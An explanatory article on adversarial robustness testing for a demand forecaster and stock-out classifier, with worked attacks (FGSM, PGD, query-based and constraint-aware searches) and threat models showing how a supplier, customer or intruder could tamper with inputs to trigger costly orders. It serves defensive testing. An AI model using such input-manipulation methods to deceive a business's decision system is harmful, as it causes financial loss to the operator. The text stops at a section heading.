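# Adversarial Robustness Testing for a Forecasting and Classification Pipeline

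## What adversarial testing adds to ordinary model testing

In adversarial robustness testing, the tester searches for input changes that make a machine-learning model err. The tester first states which inputs an attacker could alter, and by how much, and then looks for the most damaging alteration within those limits. In ordinary model testing, the tester runs the trained model on data set aside before training and reports how often, or by how much, the model is wrong, without searching for damaging changes to that data.

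Ordinary and adversarial testing can give very different results for the same model. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Their model misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered images, but 99% after each pixel was changed by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read digits altered this way easily.

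Attacks of this kind predate deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the earliest known work to 1988 and describes attacks on linear spam filters from 2004. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and showed that barely perceptible changes could make image-recognition networks misclassify every picture tested. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that even a plain weighted sum is vulnerable if it has enough inputs, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Researchers then concentrated on images, where pixel values vary continuously and the mathematics of the attack applies directly.

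Research on adversarial attacks against tabular models began later than work on image models and drew fewer researchers. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review*, found 53 studies that introduce or apply such attacks. Simonetto and Ghamizi (2024), in *TabularBench*, suspected that a lack of standard benchmarks had slowed the research, and built one that covers more than 200 models. *TabAttackBench* (2025) then compared five attacks on four kinds of model across eleven datasets. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, still called the robustness of forecasters underexplored, since most earlier work on time series had attacked classifiers. A team testing a demand forecaster therefore has much less earlier work to draw on than one testing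 an image classifier.

### A distributor's ordering pipeline

A pipeline is the whole chain from incoming data through a forecaster and a classifier to the decision they trigger. Take an invented distributor that stocks a spare part. Its forecaster, a model that predicts future values of a series from its past values and other inputs, estimates next-day demand from the orders of one, two and three days ago:

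forecast = c + 0.5 × (one day ago) + 0.3 × (two days ago) − 0.2 × (three days ago)

Here c is a constant. Adding ten units to the first of the three order figures raises the forecast by five, and adding ten to the last lowers it by two.

The forecast then goes to a classifier, a model that assigns a case to a category, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. This one estimates the risk that the part runs out. Its inputs are the forecast F and the lead time T that the supplier states for its next delivery, both in standard deviations from their usual level:

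log-odds of a stock-out = b + 0.8 × F + 0.5 × T

The term b is also a constant. Log-odds of z correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so log-odds of zero mean a probability of 0.5. If the probability is 0.5 or more, the system places an expedited order, which brings the part sooner at a higher price. One case has log-odds of −0.4, a probability of about 0.40, so the system does not place an expedited order.

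The distributor ultimately cares about decision cost, the loss caused by the action taken, rather than prediction error. Such losses include a needless express charge or an empty shelf. A large forecast error adds no decision cost if the probability stays on the correct side of 0.5, but when the probability is already close to that threshold, even a small error can trigger an order.

### Average error and worst error

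To test this classifier in the ordinary way, the distributor's analysts might hold back the last quarter's records and count the share of cases that the classifier gets right. That share is its clean accuracy, the accuracy without an attack. Behind it stands an average:

E[ L(f(x), y) ]

In this expression, x is the input, y is the correct answer, and f is the model. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y, and E is the average over cases. The result is a reasonable estimate of future performance as long as future inputs arise the same way past ones did.

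An adversarial test puts one more operation inside the average. A perturbation, written δ, is a change made to an input, and ε is its permitted size. The perturbation set S holds all the changes that the assumed attacker is able to make. For each case the tester looks for

max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y)

and only then averages over cases. An adversarial example is an input changed within S so that the model errs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a second measure that turns the problem round: fix the error, and find the smallest change that produces it.

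In the distributor's case, suppose the right decision is not to place an expedited order, and let S allow each of the classifier's two inputs to move by up to 0.35 standard deviations. (This leaves aside how anyone would move the forecast.) Both weights are positive, so the worst change raises both inputs by the full amount. The log-odds rise by 0.35 × (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.455, from −0.4 to 0.055. The probability rises from 0.40 to 0.51, and the system places an unnecessary expedited order.

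The same formula needs a small adjustment for a forecaster, because no threshold separates right forecasts from wrong ones and the true future value is still unknown at the time of the attack. Zhang and colleagues replace y with a reference series. To cause any large error, the attacker uses the model's own forecast from the unaltered data as the reference and maximises the distance from it. To produce a particular false forecast, the attacker uses that forecast as the reference and minimises the distance to it.

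A model with low average error can still make large errors on some inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) observed that training for low average loss often yields models that misclassify inputs very close to ones they classify correctly. They proposed minimising the average of the worst-case losses instead. In practice this means adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated as training proceeds. This helped, but their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, still classified only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

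Robust accuracy is the share of cases still correct under the attacks tried, and for most models nobody can compute the true worst case. Carlini and colleagues explain that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but random sampling does not find the worst case, so testers approximate it with search algorithms. A weak search misses adversarial examples and makes robust accuracy look too high. One common cause is gradient masking, a model property that makes gradient attacks, which follow the slope of the loss, fail even though adversarial examples exist. Testers address this with an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular model and defence under test. Only a certified bound, a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the output, removes the dependence on the search.

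The denominator of robust accuracy also needs checking. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that robust accuracy equals one minus the attack success rate only if the attacks start from correctly classified cases. If a classifier has 90% clean accuracy and an attack succeeds on a fifth of the cases it had right, robust accuracy is 80% on the correctly classified cases but 72% on all cases. A reader who sees only one of these numbers can easily mistake it for the other.

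### Random noise, missing data and distribution shift

Many teams test robustness in the sense of how well a model handles noise and similar disturbances. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe one such procedure from the French industrial research programme Confiance.ai. The engineer sets the largest tolerable deviation for a given intensity of disturbance, applies that disturbance to the test data and compares the outputs with the undisturbed ones. The disturbances include electrical noise, blur from a vibrating camera and lost sensor columns. The programme's tools specifically for time series apply noise functions, while adversarial attacks belong to a separate component for neural networks. The programme tried the procedure on demand forecasting, among other uses, but the results are confidential. A pipeline could pass this kind of noise test without being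 tested on any input chosen to make it fail.

In the distributor's case, if the two changes are drawn at random from the same range of ±0.35, only about 0.8% of the pairs alter the decision, because both inputs must rise by nearly the full amount. A tester who tries a hundred random pairs therefore has almost an even chance of seeing no failure, while someone who knows the signs of the two weights finds one at the first attempt.

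The difference between the effects of an attack and random noise grows quickly with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a weighted sum. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, the effects add up to ε times n times the average size of a weight. Random noise pushes some terms up and others down, and its expected effect is zero. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (*Robustness of classifiers*, 2016) proved that for a linear classifier with d inputs, random noise must be roughly √d times as large as the worst-case change to flip the answer. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly.

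Szegedy and colleagues made one small network misclassify every training image with an average change of 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. Training on noisy images also gave little protection against adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples, while two similar networks trained on noisy images misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

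The two tests may be more closely related than these numbers suggest. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) argues that errors under noise and adversarial examples are two forms of the same phenomenon. In a linear model, the error rate under a given level of noise determines the exact distance to the nearest error, and the image networks tested in the paper came close to the same relation. If a linear model errs on 1% of inputs under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. When each input has three values, a typical noisy sample is 0.17 away, almost as far as the nearest error. With 3,072 values, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, a typical sample is 5.54 away, more than twenty times the distance an attacker needs.

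The distributor's classifier has only two inputs, so on this argument a noise test is less misleading for it than for an image model. A tester who draws thousands of samples per case, and counts individual flips instead of measuring the change in overall accuracy, would find much of what a search finds. The tester could still miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. The owner might accept that failure rate under random conditions, but an attacker who has found the failing input can submit it every day.

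A missing-data test removes values and checks how the pipeline handles the gaps. If the distributor's system fills a missing order figure with the recent average, the test tries only one replacement value for each gap, usually an unremarkable one. Anyone monitoring the data feed can also see that a value is missing. An attacker would instead supply a figure that could pass for a normal day's orders but is wrong in the harmful direction.

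Distribution shift is a change in the data as a whole, such as a new season or a different mix of customers. A test for it still measures average error, but over a different population, and the evidence linking it to adversarial testing is mixed. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) treats adversarial robustness, properly measured, as a proxy for robustness to some common image corruptions. It adds that most corruptions lack a proper mathematical description of the plausible changes, without which a tester cannot compute a worst case. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that models more resistant to artificial corruptions or attacks were not correspondingly more robust to natural shifts, after adjusting for their ordinary accuracy. The two strongest correlations, 0.61 and 0.52, involved corruptions, not attacks.

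These findings are about photographs, but the reason to expect a separation also applies to the distributor's orders. A wet spring changes the orders in ways unrelated to the classifier's weights, whereas an attacker bases changes on those weights. The distributor can therefore infer little about performance under attack from success on last spring's data, or about performance next spring from a good adversarial result.

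### The assumed attacker

Every adversarial result depends on a threat model, the stated assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker who can write any lead time into the distributor's records can push the stock-out score as high as they like, and no classifier that uses lead time in this way would pass such a test. A claim that the pipeline is robust therefore has meaning only once the tester has said what S contains.

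Attacks are usually classified by the attacker's knowledge as white-box, made with full knowledge of the model, or black-box, made only by sending inputs and seeing outputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider the white-box assumption very strong and the black-box one more practical, but testers use white-box attacks to see how the system fares against the most capable opponent.

Attackers differ in where they can alter the data. An evasion attack changes the inputs to a trained model, while a poisoning attack changes the data used to train or retrain a model. In the distributor's pipeline, one false order record can do both. It is an input to three successive daily forecasts, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, and it becomes training data if the distributor later refits the forecaster on its own records.

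## Who could change which inputs

To decide what belongs in the perturbation set S, the distributor has to know who can write to the data the pipeline reads. A practical place to start is a data-flow diagram, with a box for each outside party, program and data store, and an arrow for each movement of data between them.

In the distributor's diagram, customers enter orders through a web portal, which adds them to an order table. The forecaster reads three daily totals from that table and writes its forecast to a second table. The classifier reads the forecast and the lead time, which the supplier types into a separate portal. If the classifier indicates an expedited order, the system sends one to the supplier. A sensor on the shelf records whether the part ran out, and the analysts use that record as the label (the correct answer) when they retrain the classifier.

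The analysts then draw a line around everything the distributor runs itself. Every arrow that crosses the line inwards carries data that somebody else writes. Inside the line, an employee or an intruder could alter a value in any table without going through a portal. For a computed value, the analysts follow the arrows back to the data that a person or a device enters. The forecast leads back to the order portal, so an outsider can change it by placing orders.

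A diagram like this covers more than the model. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) object that the usual threat model describes only the attacker's relationship to the model, which is one component of a larger system. Some inputs never reach a model because an earlier rule handles them first.

### Goals and capabilities

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attackers' goals into three groups. An availability attack denies other people timely and reliable service. An integrity attack makes the system produce the predictions the attacker wants, and a privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model.

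Integrity matters most to the distributor, because a wrong prediction can lead directly to a wrong ordering decision. Availability matters mainly at retraining, when enough bad records could spoil every later forecast. Some availability attacks make a neural network compute for longer, but a sum of four terms takes too little computation for this to matter much. Privacy matters because the supplier can gradually learn where the classifier's threshold lies by noting which quoted lead times bring in expedited orders, and can then use that knowledge in an integrity attack.

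Vassilev and colleagues also list six capabilities: control of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs to the deployed model and the source code; the ability to query the model; and a "label limit", which means whether the attacker can set the labels of training examples. The supplier and the customer each control some of the inputs and, whenever the distributor refits its models, some of the training data. The supplier can also query the classifier in a limited way, by submitting one quote at a time and seeing the decision. Neither controls the parameters or the code, but an intruder could, as could a vendor whose software the distributor installs. The taxonomy leaves attacks on the underlying computers to ordinary cybersecurity, so it covers the false records an intruder writes but not the break-in itself.

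### Input by input

For each input, the analysts ask who writes it, who gains from changing it, how far and when that person could change it, how much money or effort the change would take, and how likely the distributor is to notice. The answers depend largely on the kind of input. The person who fills in a self-reported field often has a stake in the result. The publisher of an outside feed, such as a weather service, usually has no stake, but a false value in the feed reaches every subscriber. Tampering with a sensor generally requires physical access. Outsiders cannot directly write internally computed features or the forecast, but they can alter both by changing the data used to compute them. A false training label has no effect until the next retraining.

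*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction for lenders and payment firms. Attackers can often manipulate repayment amounts, transaction frequency or self-reported income, but not date of birth or account age.

| Input | Kind | Who could change it, and why | How far and when | Cost and chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated lead time | Self-reported field | The supplier, who earns more from expedited orders | Up to three days above the true figure, at each quote | Almost free; arrival dates later expose a pattern of false quotes |
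| Daily order totals | Outside feed | A customer, who wants the part kept in stock at the distributor's expense | Up to 15 extra units a day, on the two days before the decision | Staff time and perhaps a cancellation fee; repeated cancellations stand out |
| Record of stock-outs | Sensor reading, later a training label | A warehouse employee hiding a mistake, or an intruder | One record at a time, with no effect until retraining | Requires presence in the warehouse or a break-in; a stock count exposes it |
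| Averages and spreads used for scaling | Internally computed feature | An intruder; suppliers and customers only slowly, through their own entries | Any accepted value, at any time | A break-in; recalculation exposes it |
| Stored forecast | The forecast itself | An intruder; customers only through their orders | Any accepted value, after the forecaster runs and before the classifier does | A break-in; recalculation exposes it |

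Whether an attack is worth making often depends on the last column. Suppose an expedited order earns the supplier an extra £300. Suppose also that the distributor compares quotes with arrival dates, catches one false quote in fifty, and responds by ending a contract worth £30,000. Each false quote then costs the supplier £600 on average, twice what it brings in. If nobody compares quotes with arrival dates, every false quote that triggers an order is profitable. The supplier could also defeat the check by delivering late on purpose to match the false quote, but it would then get a reputation for slow delivery.

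Researchers rarely estimate the money or human effort an attack requires. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues count 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave the cost of an attack in money, and none counted human effort. Attack papers usually measured the number of queries to the model instead.

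The intruder runs a different kind of risk from the other two. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that attacking a model through its inputs uses the system as intended, though for unintended purposes, and is much safer than actively hacking the network. An intruder has no innocent explanation, whereas a supplier who quotes twelve days instead of ten can say they were being cautious.

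### Three attackers, three perturbation sets

The analysts turn the table into perturbation sets by writing down each attacker's possible changes in ordinary units, then converting them to the model's units. The following figures are invented for illustration. The usual lead time is ten days, with a standard deviation of two, and the supplier quotes in whole days. One standard deviation of the forecast is 20 units. The distributor checks the credit of any customer who orders more than 15 extra units in a day. It fixes each daily total at midnight and does not correct it for later cancellations.

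Supplier: add 0, 1, 2 or 3 days to the lead time; leave the orders alone.

Customer: add between 0 and 15 whole units to each daily total; leave the lead time alone.

Intruder: enter any value that the database accepts.

The case from the previous section has log-odds of −0.4, just below the threshold for an expedited order. Two extra days are one standard deviation of lead time, which adds 0.5 and brings the log-odds to 0.1. The supplier therefore gets the expedited order by quoting a lead time two days too long.

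The customer needs two days of false orders. Fifteen extra units on the day before the decision raise the forecast by 7.5 units, or 0.375 standard deviations, which adds only 0.3 to the log-odds. Another 15 units on the day before that raise the forecast by a further 4.5 units. Together they raise it by 12 units, or 0.6 standard deviations, which adds 0.48 to the log-odds and brings them to 0.08. A day later, the same false orders raise the forecast by only 1.5 units, and the day after that they lower it by 3, because the oldest order figure has a negative weight.

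If the database rejects lead times above 30 days, the intruder can raise the usual ten days to at most 30. That is an increase of ten standard deviations, which adds 5 to the log-odds. An intruder who would rather leave the shelf empty can enter a short lead time or a low forecast instead.

The next table compares these sets with two that use the same ε for both of the classifier's inputs. The last column gives the lowest stock-out probability, before any tampering, at which the attacker can trigger an expedited order.

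| Permitted changes | Largest rise in log-odds | Lowest starting probability that can trigger an order |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs by up to 0.35 standard deviations | 0.455 | 0.39 |
| Customer | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Supplier | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Supplier and customer together | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Both inputs by up to 1.5 standard deviations | 1.95 | 0.12 |
| Intruder, lead time only | 5.0 | 0.007 |

With ε = 0.35 for both inputs, the result is close to the customer's, but only by coincidence. The test allows changes to the lead time, which the customer cannot change, and limits the forecast increase to 7 units, although the customer can add 12. It represents the supplier even less well. The limit of 0.35 standard deviations is 0.7 days, and a supplier who quotes in whole days must change a quote by at least one day, so the test excludes every false quote the supplier could give. It also allows changes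 to the forecast that the supplier cannot make.

Raising ε to 1.5 covers the supplier's three days, but it also lets the forecast move by 30 units. Every case with a stock-out probability above 12% would then count as vulnerable, including many that the two outsiders could not push over the threshold even together. No realistic ε covers the intruder, who can overwrite the stored forecast, and a classifier that withstood such an attack would have to ignore its inputs. To guard against the intruder, the distributor should use database permissions, change logs and a recalculation of the forecast before each decision.

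Some recent work on tabular models keeps a single ε and adds other restrictions. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* sets ε at 0.05, as earlier tabular studies had done, and then bounds individual features. *CaFA* (2025), which presents an attack method for tabular classifiers, criticises such general limits because they may let an attacker alter many features at once and ignore the differences between features. Its own cost measure counts both the size of the changes and the number of features changed. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) restricts its attacks to features that borrowers can change, but acknowledges that the attacks still do not fully reflect borrowers' incentives or lenders' checks. A team has to learn about these matters of cost and detection from the people who run the process.

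### What outsiders can reach in practice

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about how much access outsiders usually have to their systems. They recruited respondents through social media, personal contacts and professional Slack groups between April and July 2023. In an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions, each respondent chose one project and stated whether third parties could access its training data, model, inputs and outputs. About half of the respondents had models in production.

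Outsiders could reach the training data in 6.6% of projects and the model itself in 7.7%. They could query the model in 39.5% and see its outputs in 49.1%. In the most common combination, reported by 32.8% of respondents, outsiders could query the model and see its outputs but could not reach the model itself or its training data. Another 25.1% gave outsiders none of these kinds of access. These percentages include people who skipped questions. Among the 203 who answered all four questions, about 44% reported the most common combination.

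A white-box evasion attack requires access to both the model and its inputs, a condition that only 4.1% of projects met. When model access was not required, the figure rose to 34.6%, but the number of permitted queries was often too small for published attacks. Grosse and colleagues compared respondents' answers with a survey of 11 black-box attacks, eight of which needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range, while 36.5% allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% allowed an unlimited number.

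The distributor's supplier can make relatively few queries. At one quote a week, it would need almost two years to make 100, and demand would change in the meantime. The customer learns even less, since a well-stocked shelf has many possible causes. Apruzzese and colleagues call such systems "invisible", meaning that ordinary users may not know whether, when or why the system responded to their actions.

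The survey is a limited guide to risk because its respondents came mostly from Europe and North America and could report only the routes they knew about. Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be higher. The questions also covered access to a project in general, but the distributor needs to know which fields each outsider can write to.

Academic studies often assume much more access. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) considers large pretrained models that classify new rows of a table by comparing them with labelled example rows. It assumes an attacker, who might be someone seeking a loan, with access to both the model's weights and the example rows. A real loan applicant would normally see only the application form and, later, the decision.

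Apruzzese and colleagues looked for attackers who behave as the academic studies assume. They found no incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They also examined web pages that had confused a security company's phishing detector. Vassilev and colleagues report that the detector had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain and that Apruzzese's team identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

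The third source was a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so a low query count did not mean a quick attack.

The phishing evidence cannot rule out skilled attacks. Analysts received only the pages the detector was uncertain about, so they would not have seen a page altered well enough for the detector to pass it with confidence. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

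### Whether to test with full knowledge

White-box tests may be of little use when outsiders seldom see the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues this for network intrusion detectors, because real attackers lack the gradients, outsiders cannot query the detectors, and the features constrain one another. It concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) likewise rate white-box attacks as impractical against most companies, except after a data breach or when the model is shipped to users.

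The argument for white-box testing depends on separating what an attacker knows from what the attacker can change. Knowledge only helps the attacker pick the most damaging change within the perturbation set. The worst damage found by a tester with full knowledge is therefore an upper limit on what a less-informed supplier could do, provided that the search is thorough and the set correctly describes what the supplier can change. The distributor can also run the test easily because it already has the weights.

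Secrecy may not last either, because employees leave and databases leak. Vassilev and colleagues describe grey-box attackers, who have partial information, such as the model's features or data similar to its training data. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack on it and try the same changes on the real one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who searches without gradients, trying random variations of a file and keeping the best one at each step.

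A reasonable compromise is to assume that the supplier knows the model fully but can change only the inputs it could change in practice. Many academic tests give the attacker extensive knowledge and extensive control over inputs, which makes a failure hard to interpret. If a white-box search through the supplier's actual options finds no failure, the distributor has good grounds for reassurance. If it finds one, the analysts still have to judge whether the supplier could discover it.

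In a pipeline this small, the supplier could probably work out an attack without seeing the weights. Anyone in the trade knows that a longer lead time makes a shortage more likely, so the supplier would know to quote a longer one. Suppose the supplier adds one day to the quote. The log-odds rise only to −0.15, so no expedited order arrives. If the other figures are the same at the next quote, adding two days triggers the order.

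## Attacks on the classifier

The supplier found a successful attack by quoting eleven days and then twelve. Trial and error is enough when there is only one input to change. Classifiers in applied work often have dozens or hundreds of inputs, and a tester then needs an algorithm to find the harmful change. The main algorithms differ in how much access to the model they need.

### Following the gradient

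A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input. Someone who has the gradient of the loss knows which way to move each input to make the model more wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes one step in that direction:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, and "sign" replaces each component of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, depending on whether it is positive, negative or zero. Every input with a nonzero component therefore moves up or down by the full permitted amount.

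In the distributor's case with log-odds of −0.4, the right decision is not to place an expedited order. Under the usual loss for logistic regression, the loss's slope for each input is the stock-out probability times the input's weight. That gives 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the forecast and 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 for the lead time. Both are positive, so FGSM raises both inputs by ε, and the log-odds rise by 1.3ε. The decision flips when ε reaches 0.4/1.3, or about 0.31 standard deviations. If only the lead time can change, the log-odds rise by 0.5ε, and ε has to reach 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.6 days. A supplier who quotes in whole days would have to add two.

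These figures come from limiting the change to each input separately. Many tabular studies instead limit the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. By that measure, the nearest failure is 0.4/√(0.8² + 0.5²) = 0.42 away, with the forecast up by 0.36 and the lead time up by 0.22. An ε of 0.31 in one test and 0.42 in another can therefore describe the same weakness.

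FGSM finds the worst case here because the log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, so the slopes are the same everywhere. In a neural network, the slopes can change with the input. Suppose the distributor switches to a network whose log-odds rise to 0.1 at two extra days of lead time, then fall to −0.2 at three because very long quotes in the past came with part-deliveries. If the test allows three extra days, FGSM checks only the third day, where the decision is still correct, and misses the failure at two days.

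Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

next x = Π( x + α × sign(∇L(x, y)) )

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any input outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. With half-day steps, PGD would reach the failure at two extra days. On the distributor's original classifier, with ε = 0.35 and steps of 0.1, the first three steps raise the log-odds from −0.4 to −0.27, −0.14 and then −0.01. A fourth step would bring the total change in each input to 0.4, so the projection cuts it back to 0.35 and the log-odds end at 0.055, the same value FGSM gives. PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss, so testers often restart it from random points within the permitted range.

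### Searching with queries alone

A black-box attacker cannot compute the model's gradient but can estimate it if the model returns probabilities. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) names zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) as an early attack of this type. ZOO uses finite differences, submitting two slightly different values of one input and dividing the change in output by the gap between them. For the distributor's lead time, values 0.1 standard deviations above and below the true one give stock-out probabilities of 0.413 and 0.389, and dividing the difference by 0.2 gives a slope of 0.12. The same calculation for the forecast gives 0.19, so the attacker learns from four queries which way to move each input and which has the stronger effect. A full gradient for a model with 756 inputs would take 1,512 queries, so attacks like ZOO work on a few inputs at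 a time.

Later work focused on using fewer queries. SimBA, short for "simple black-box attack", does not use slopes. It picks a random direction, such as a single input, and tries a fixed step upwards. If the probability of the correct class falls, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise, it tries the same step downwards. With steps of 0.31 standard deviations, it needs only two queries here. Raising the forecast brings the log-odds to −0.152, and then raising the lead time brings them to 0.003.

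Label-only attacks such as Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump suit the distributor's supplier, who sees only the decision. These attacks start from an input that already gets the wrong decision and move it back towards the original while keeping the decision wrong. If a quote of thirteen days got the supplier an express order, the supplier could try twelve next, then eleven.

An attacker who can make very few queries may transfer an attack from a substitute model. Suppose the supplier's substitute has weights of 0.6 and 0.7 and gives the case log-odds of −0.3. The weights are wrong but their signs are right, so FGSM moves both inputs in the correct direction and flips the substitute at ε = 0.23. The same change raises the real classifier's log-odds only to −0.1, so the attacker would have to push the substitute well past its threshold to be confident of flipping the real classifier.

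It is hard to predict how well attacks transfer from one model to another. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, adversarial examples made against RLN, a neural network for credit scoring, cut the accuracy of a second network, TabNet, from 67.5% to 5.5%. The same examples cut a third network, STG, only from 66.0% to 63.7%.

### Which altered records are valid

An attack on tabular data has to produce a record that could exist, whereas an image attack can give a pixel any brightness. Simonetto and colleagues sort the rules for a valid record into four kinds. Mutability rules list the fields the attacker cannot change. Boundary rules set each field's minimum and maximum, and type rules specify whether it holds a continuous number, a whole number or a category. Relation rules connect fields. For example, the number of open accounts in a credit record cannot exceed the total number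 of accounts.

The distributor's FGSM result at ε = 0.31 breaks several such rules. It adds 0.62 days to the lead time, although the supplier quotes in whole days. It also adds 6.15 units to the forecast, which must equal the output of the forecaster's formula on the order table. To get that increase from the previous day's orders, a customer would have to order 12.3 extra units. If the tester rounds this to 12 units and no extra days, the log-odds reach only −0.16 and the decision does not change. Rounding the added lead time up to one day would raise the log-odds to 0.09, but ε is too small to allow a full extra day.

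Categorical features cause a similar problem. Models usually store a category as a set of columns, with a 1 in one column and 0 in the rest. A gradient attack treats these columns as ordinary numbers, so it may produce an invalid record with 0.4 in one category's column and 0.3 in another's.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an attack that ignores the data's rules can distort a result. The researchers attacked a network intrusion detector built with CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, using 1,000 records with four input fields. When the HopSkipJump attack ignored the rules, it changed 81.8% of the predictions, but it also produced values as high as 247,739 in columns meant to hold 0 or 1. When the researchers rounded the whole-number field and restored a single value for each category, the share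 of changed predictions fell to 42.9%.

That lower figure still understates the detector's weakness. The researchers repaired the records only after HopSkipJump had finished, so the repair could undo a successful attack. A2PM, a method that fits its changes to tabular data, altered 89.2% of the predictions in 0.17 seconds. Silva and colleagues also give each model a robustness score from 0 to 100 that discounts unrealistic records. The detector's worst-case score was 73 against attacks that ignored the constraints and 13 against attacks that followed them. A tester who ignores constraints can therefore overstate a model's weakness by counting impossible records, or understate it by discarding those records afterwards and missing valid failures that a better search would have found.

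Engineers must first write down the rules that valid records follow. They can take many from the database's own definitions, and *CaFA* mines others from the data. The mined rules are denial constraints, which forbid certain combinations of values. In the paper's phishing example, a web page cannot have 100% empty links and only 20% external links. The mining tolerates a few exceptions because real data contain mistakes. After an attack, a solver adjusts the altered record to fit the rules while trying to preserve the misclassification. Mined rules can be loose enough to admit impossible records or strict enough to reject genuine ones.

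Some researchers concluded that such rules make models safer, because attacks that obeyed them succeeded at most 60% of the time. *CaFA* reached 87.6% with rules mined by the same method, so the earlier low rate was largely due to a weak attack.

### Constrained Adaptive Attack

Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA; Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) builds the rules into the search from the start. It combines a fast gradient stage with a slower genetic one.

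The gradient stage turns each relation into a penalty, which is zero for a valid record and grows as the record moves further from validity. For the rule on open accounts the penalty is max(0, open − total), so a record with twelve open accounts out of ten has a penalty of 2. The attack then tries to increase

L(f(x), y) − sum of the penalties

After each step, the attack projects the record back to within ε of the original, then repairs every field that a rule defines by a formula. In the distributor's pipeline, the repair would recalculate the forecast from the order totals.

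The step size starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, the attack halves it if the objective has risen in fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps, or if the step size was not halved at the last checkpoint and the best value has not improved since. Each move also keeps part of the previous one as momentum. The attack runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, in case every path from the original leads to invalid records.

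When this stage fails, a genetic algorithm called MOEVA runs next. It combines and mutates altered copies of the record to make new ones, then keeps those that do best on three criteria: a low probability for the correct class, a small change and few broken rules. MOEVA needs only the model's outputs, but at its usual setting of 100 generations with 100 new copies each, it tries about 10,000 versions of one record. The distributor can run that many on its own server, but the supplier cannot.

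Each stage finds failures that the other misses. In a comparison of five neural networks on four datasets, Simonetto and colleagues found 477 records for which only the gradient stage succeeded and 953 for which only MOEVA did. The gradient stage is much faster, so running it first cut the total time by up to a factor of five.

### What TabularBench found

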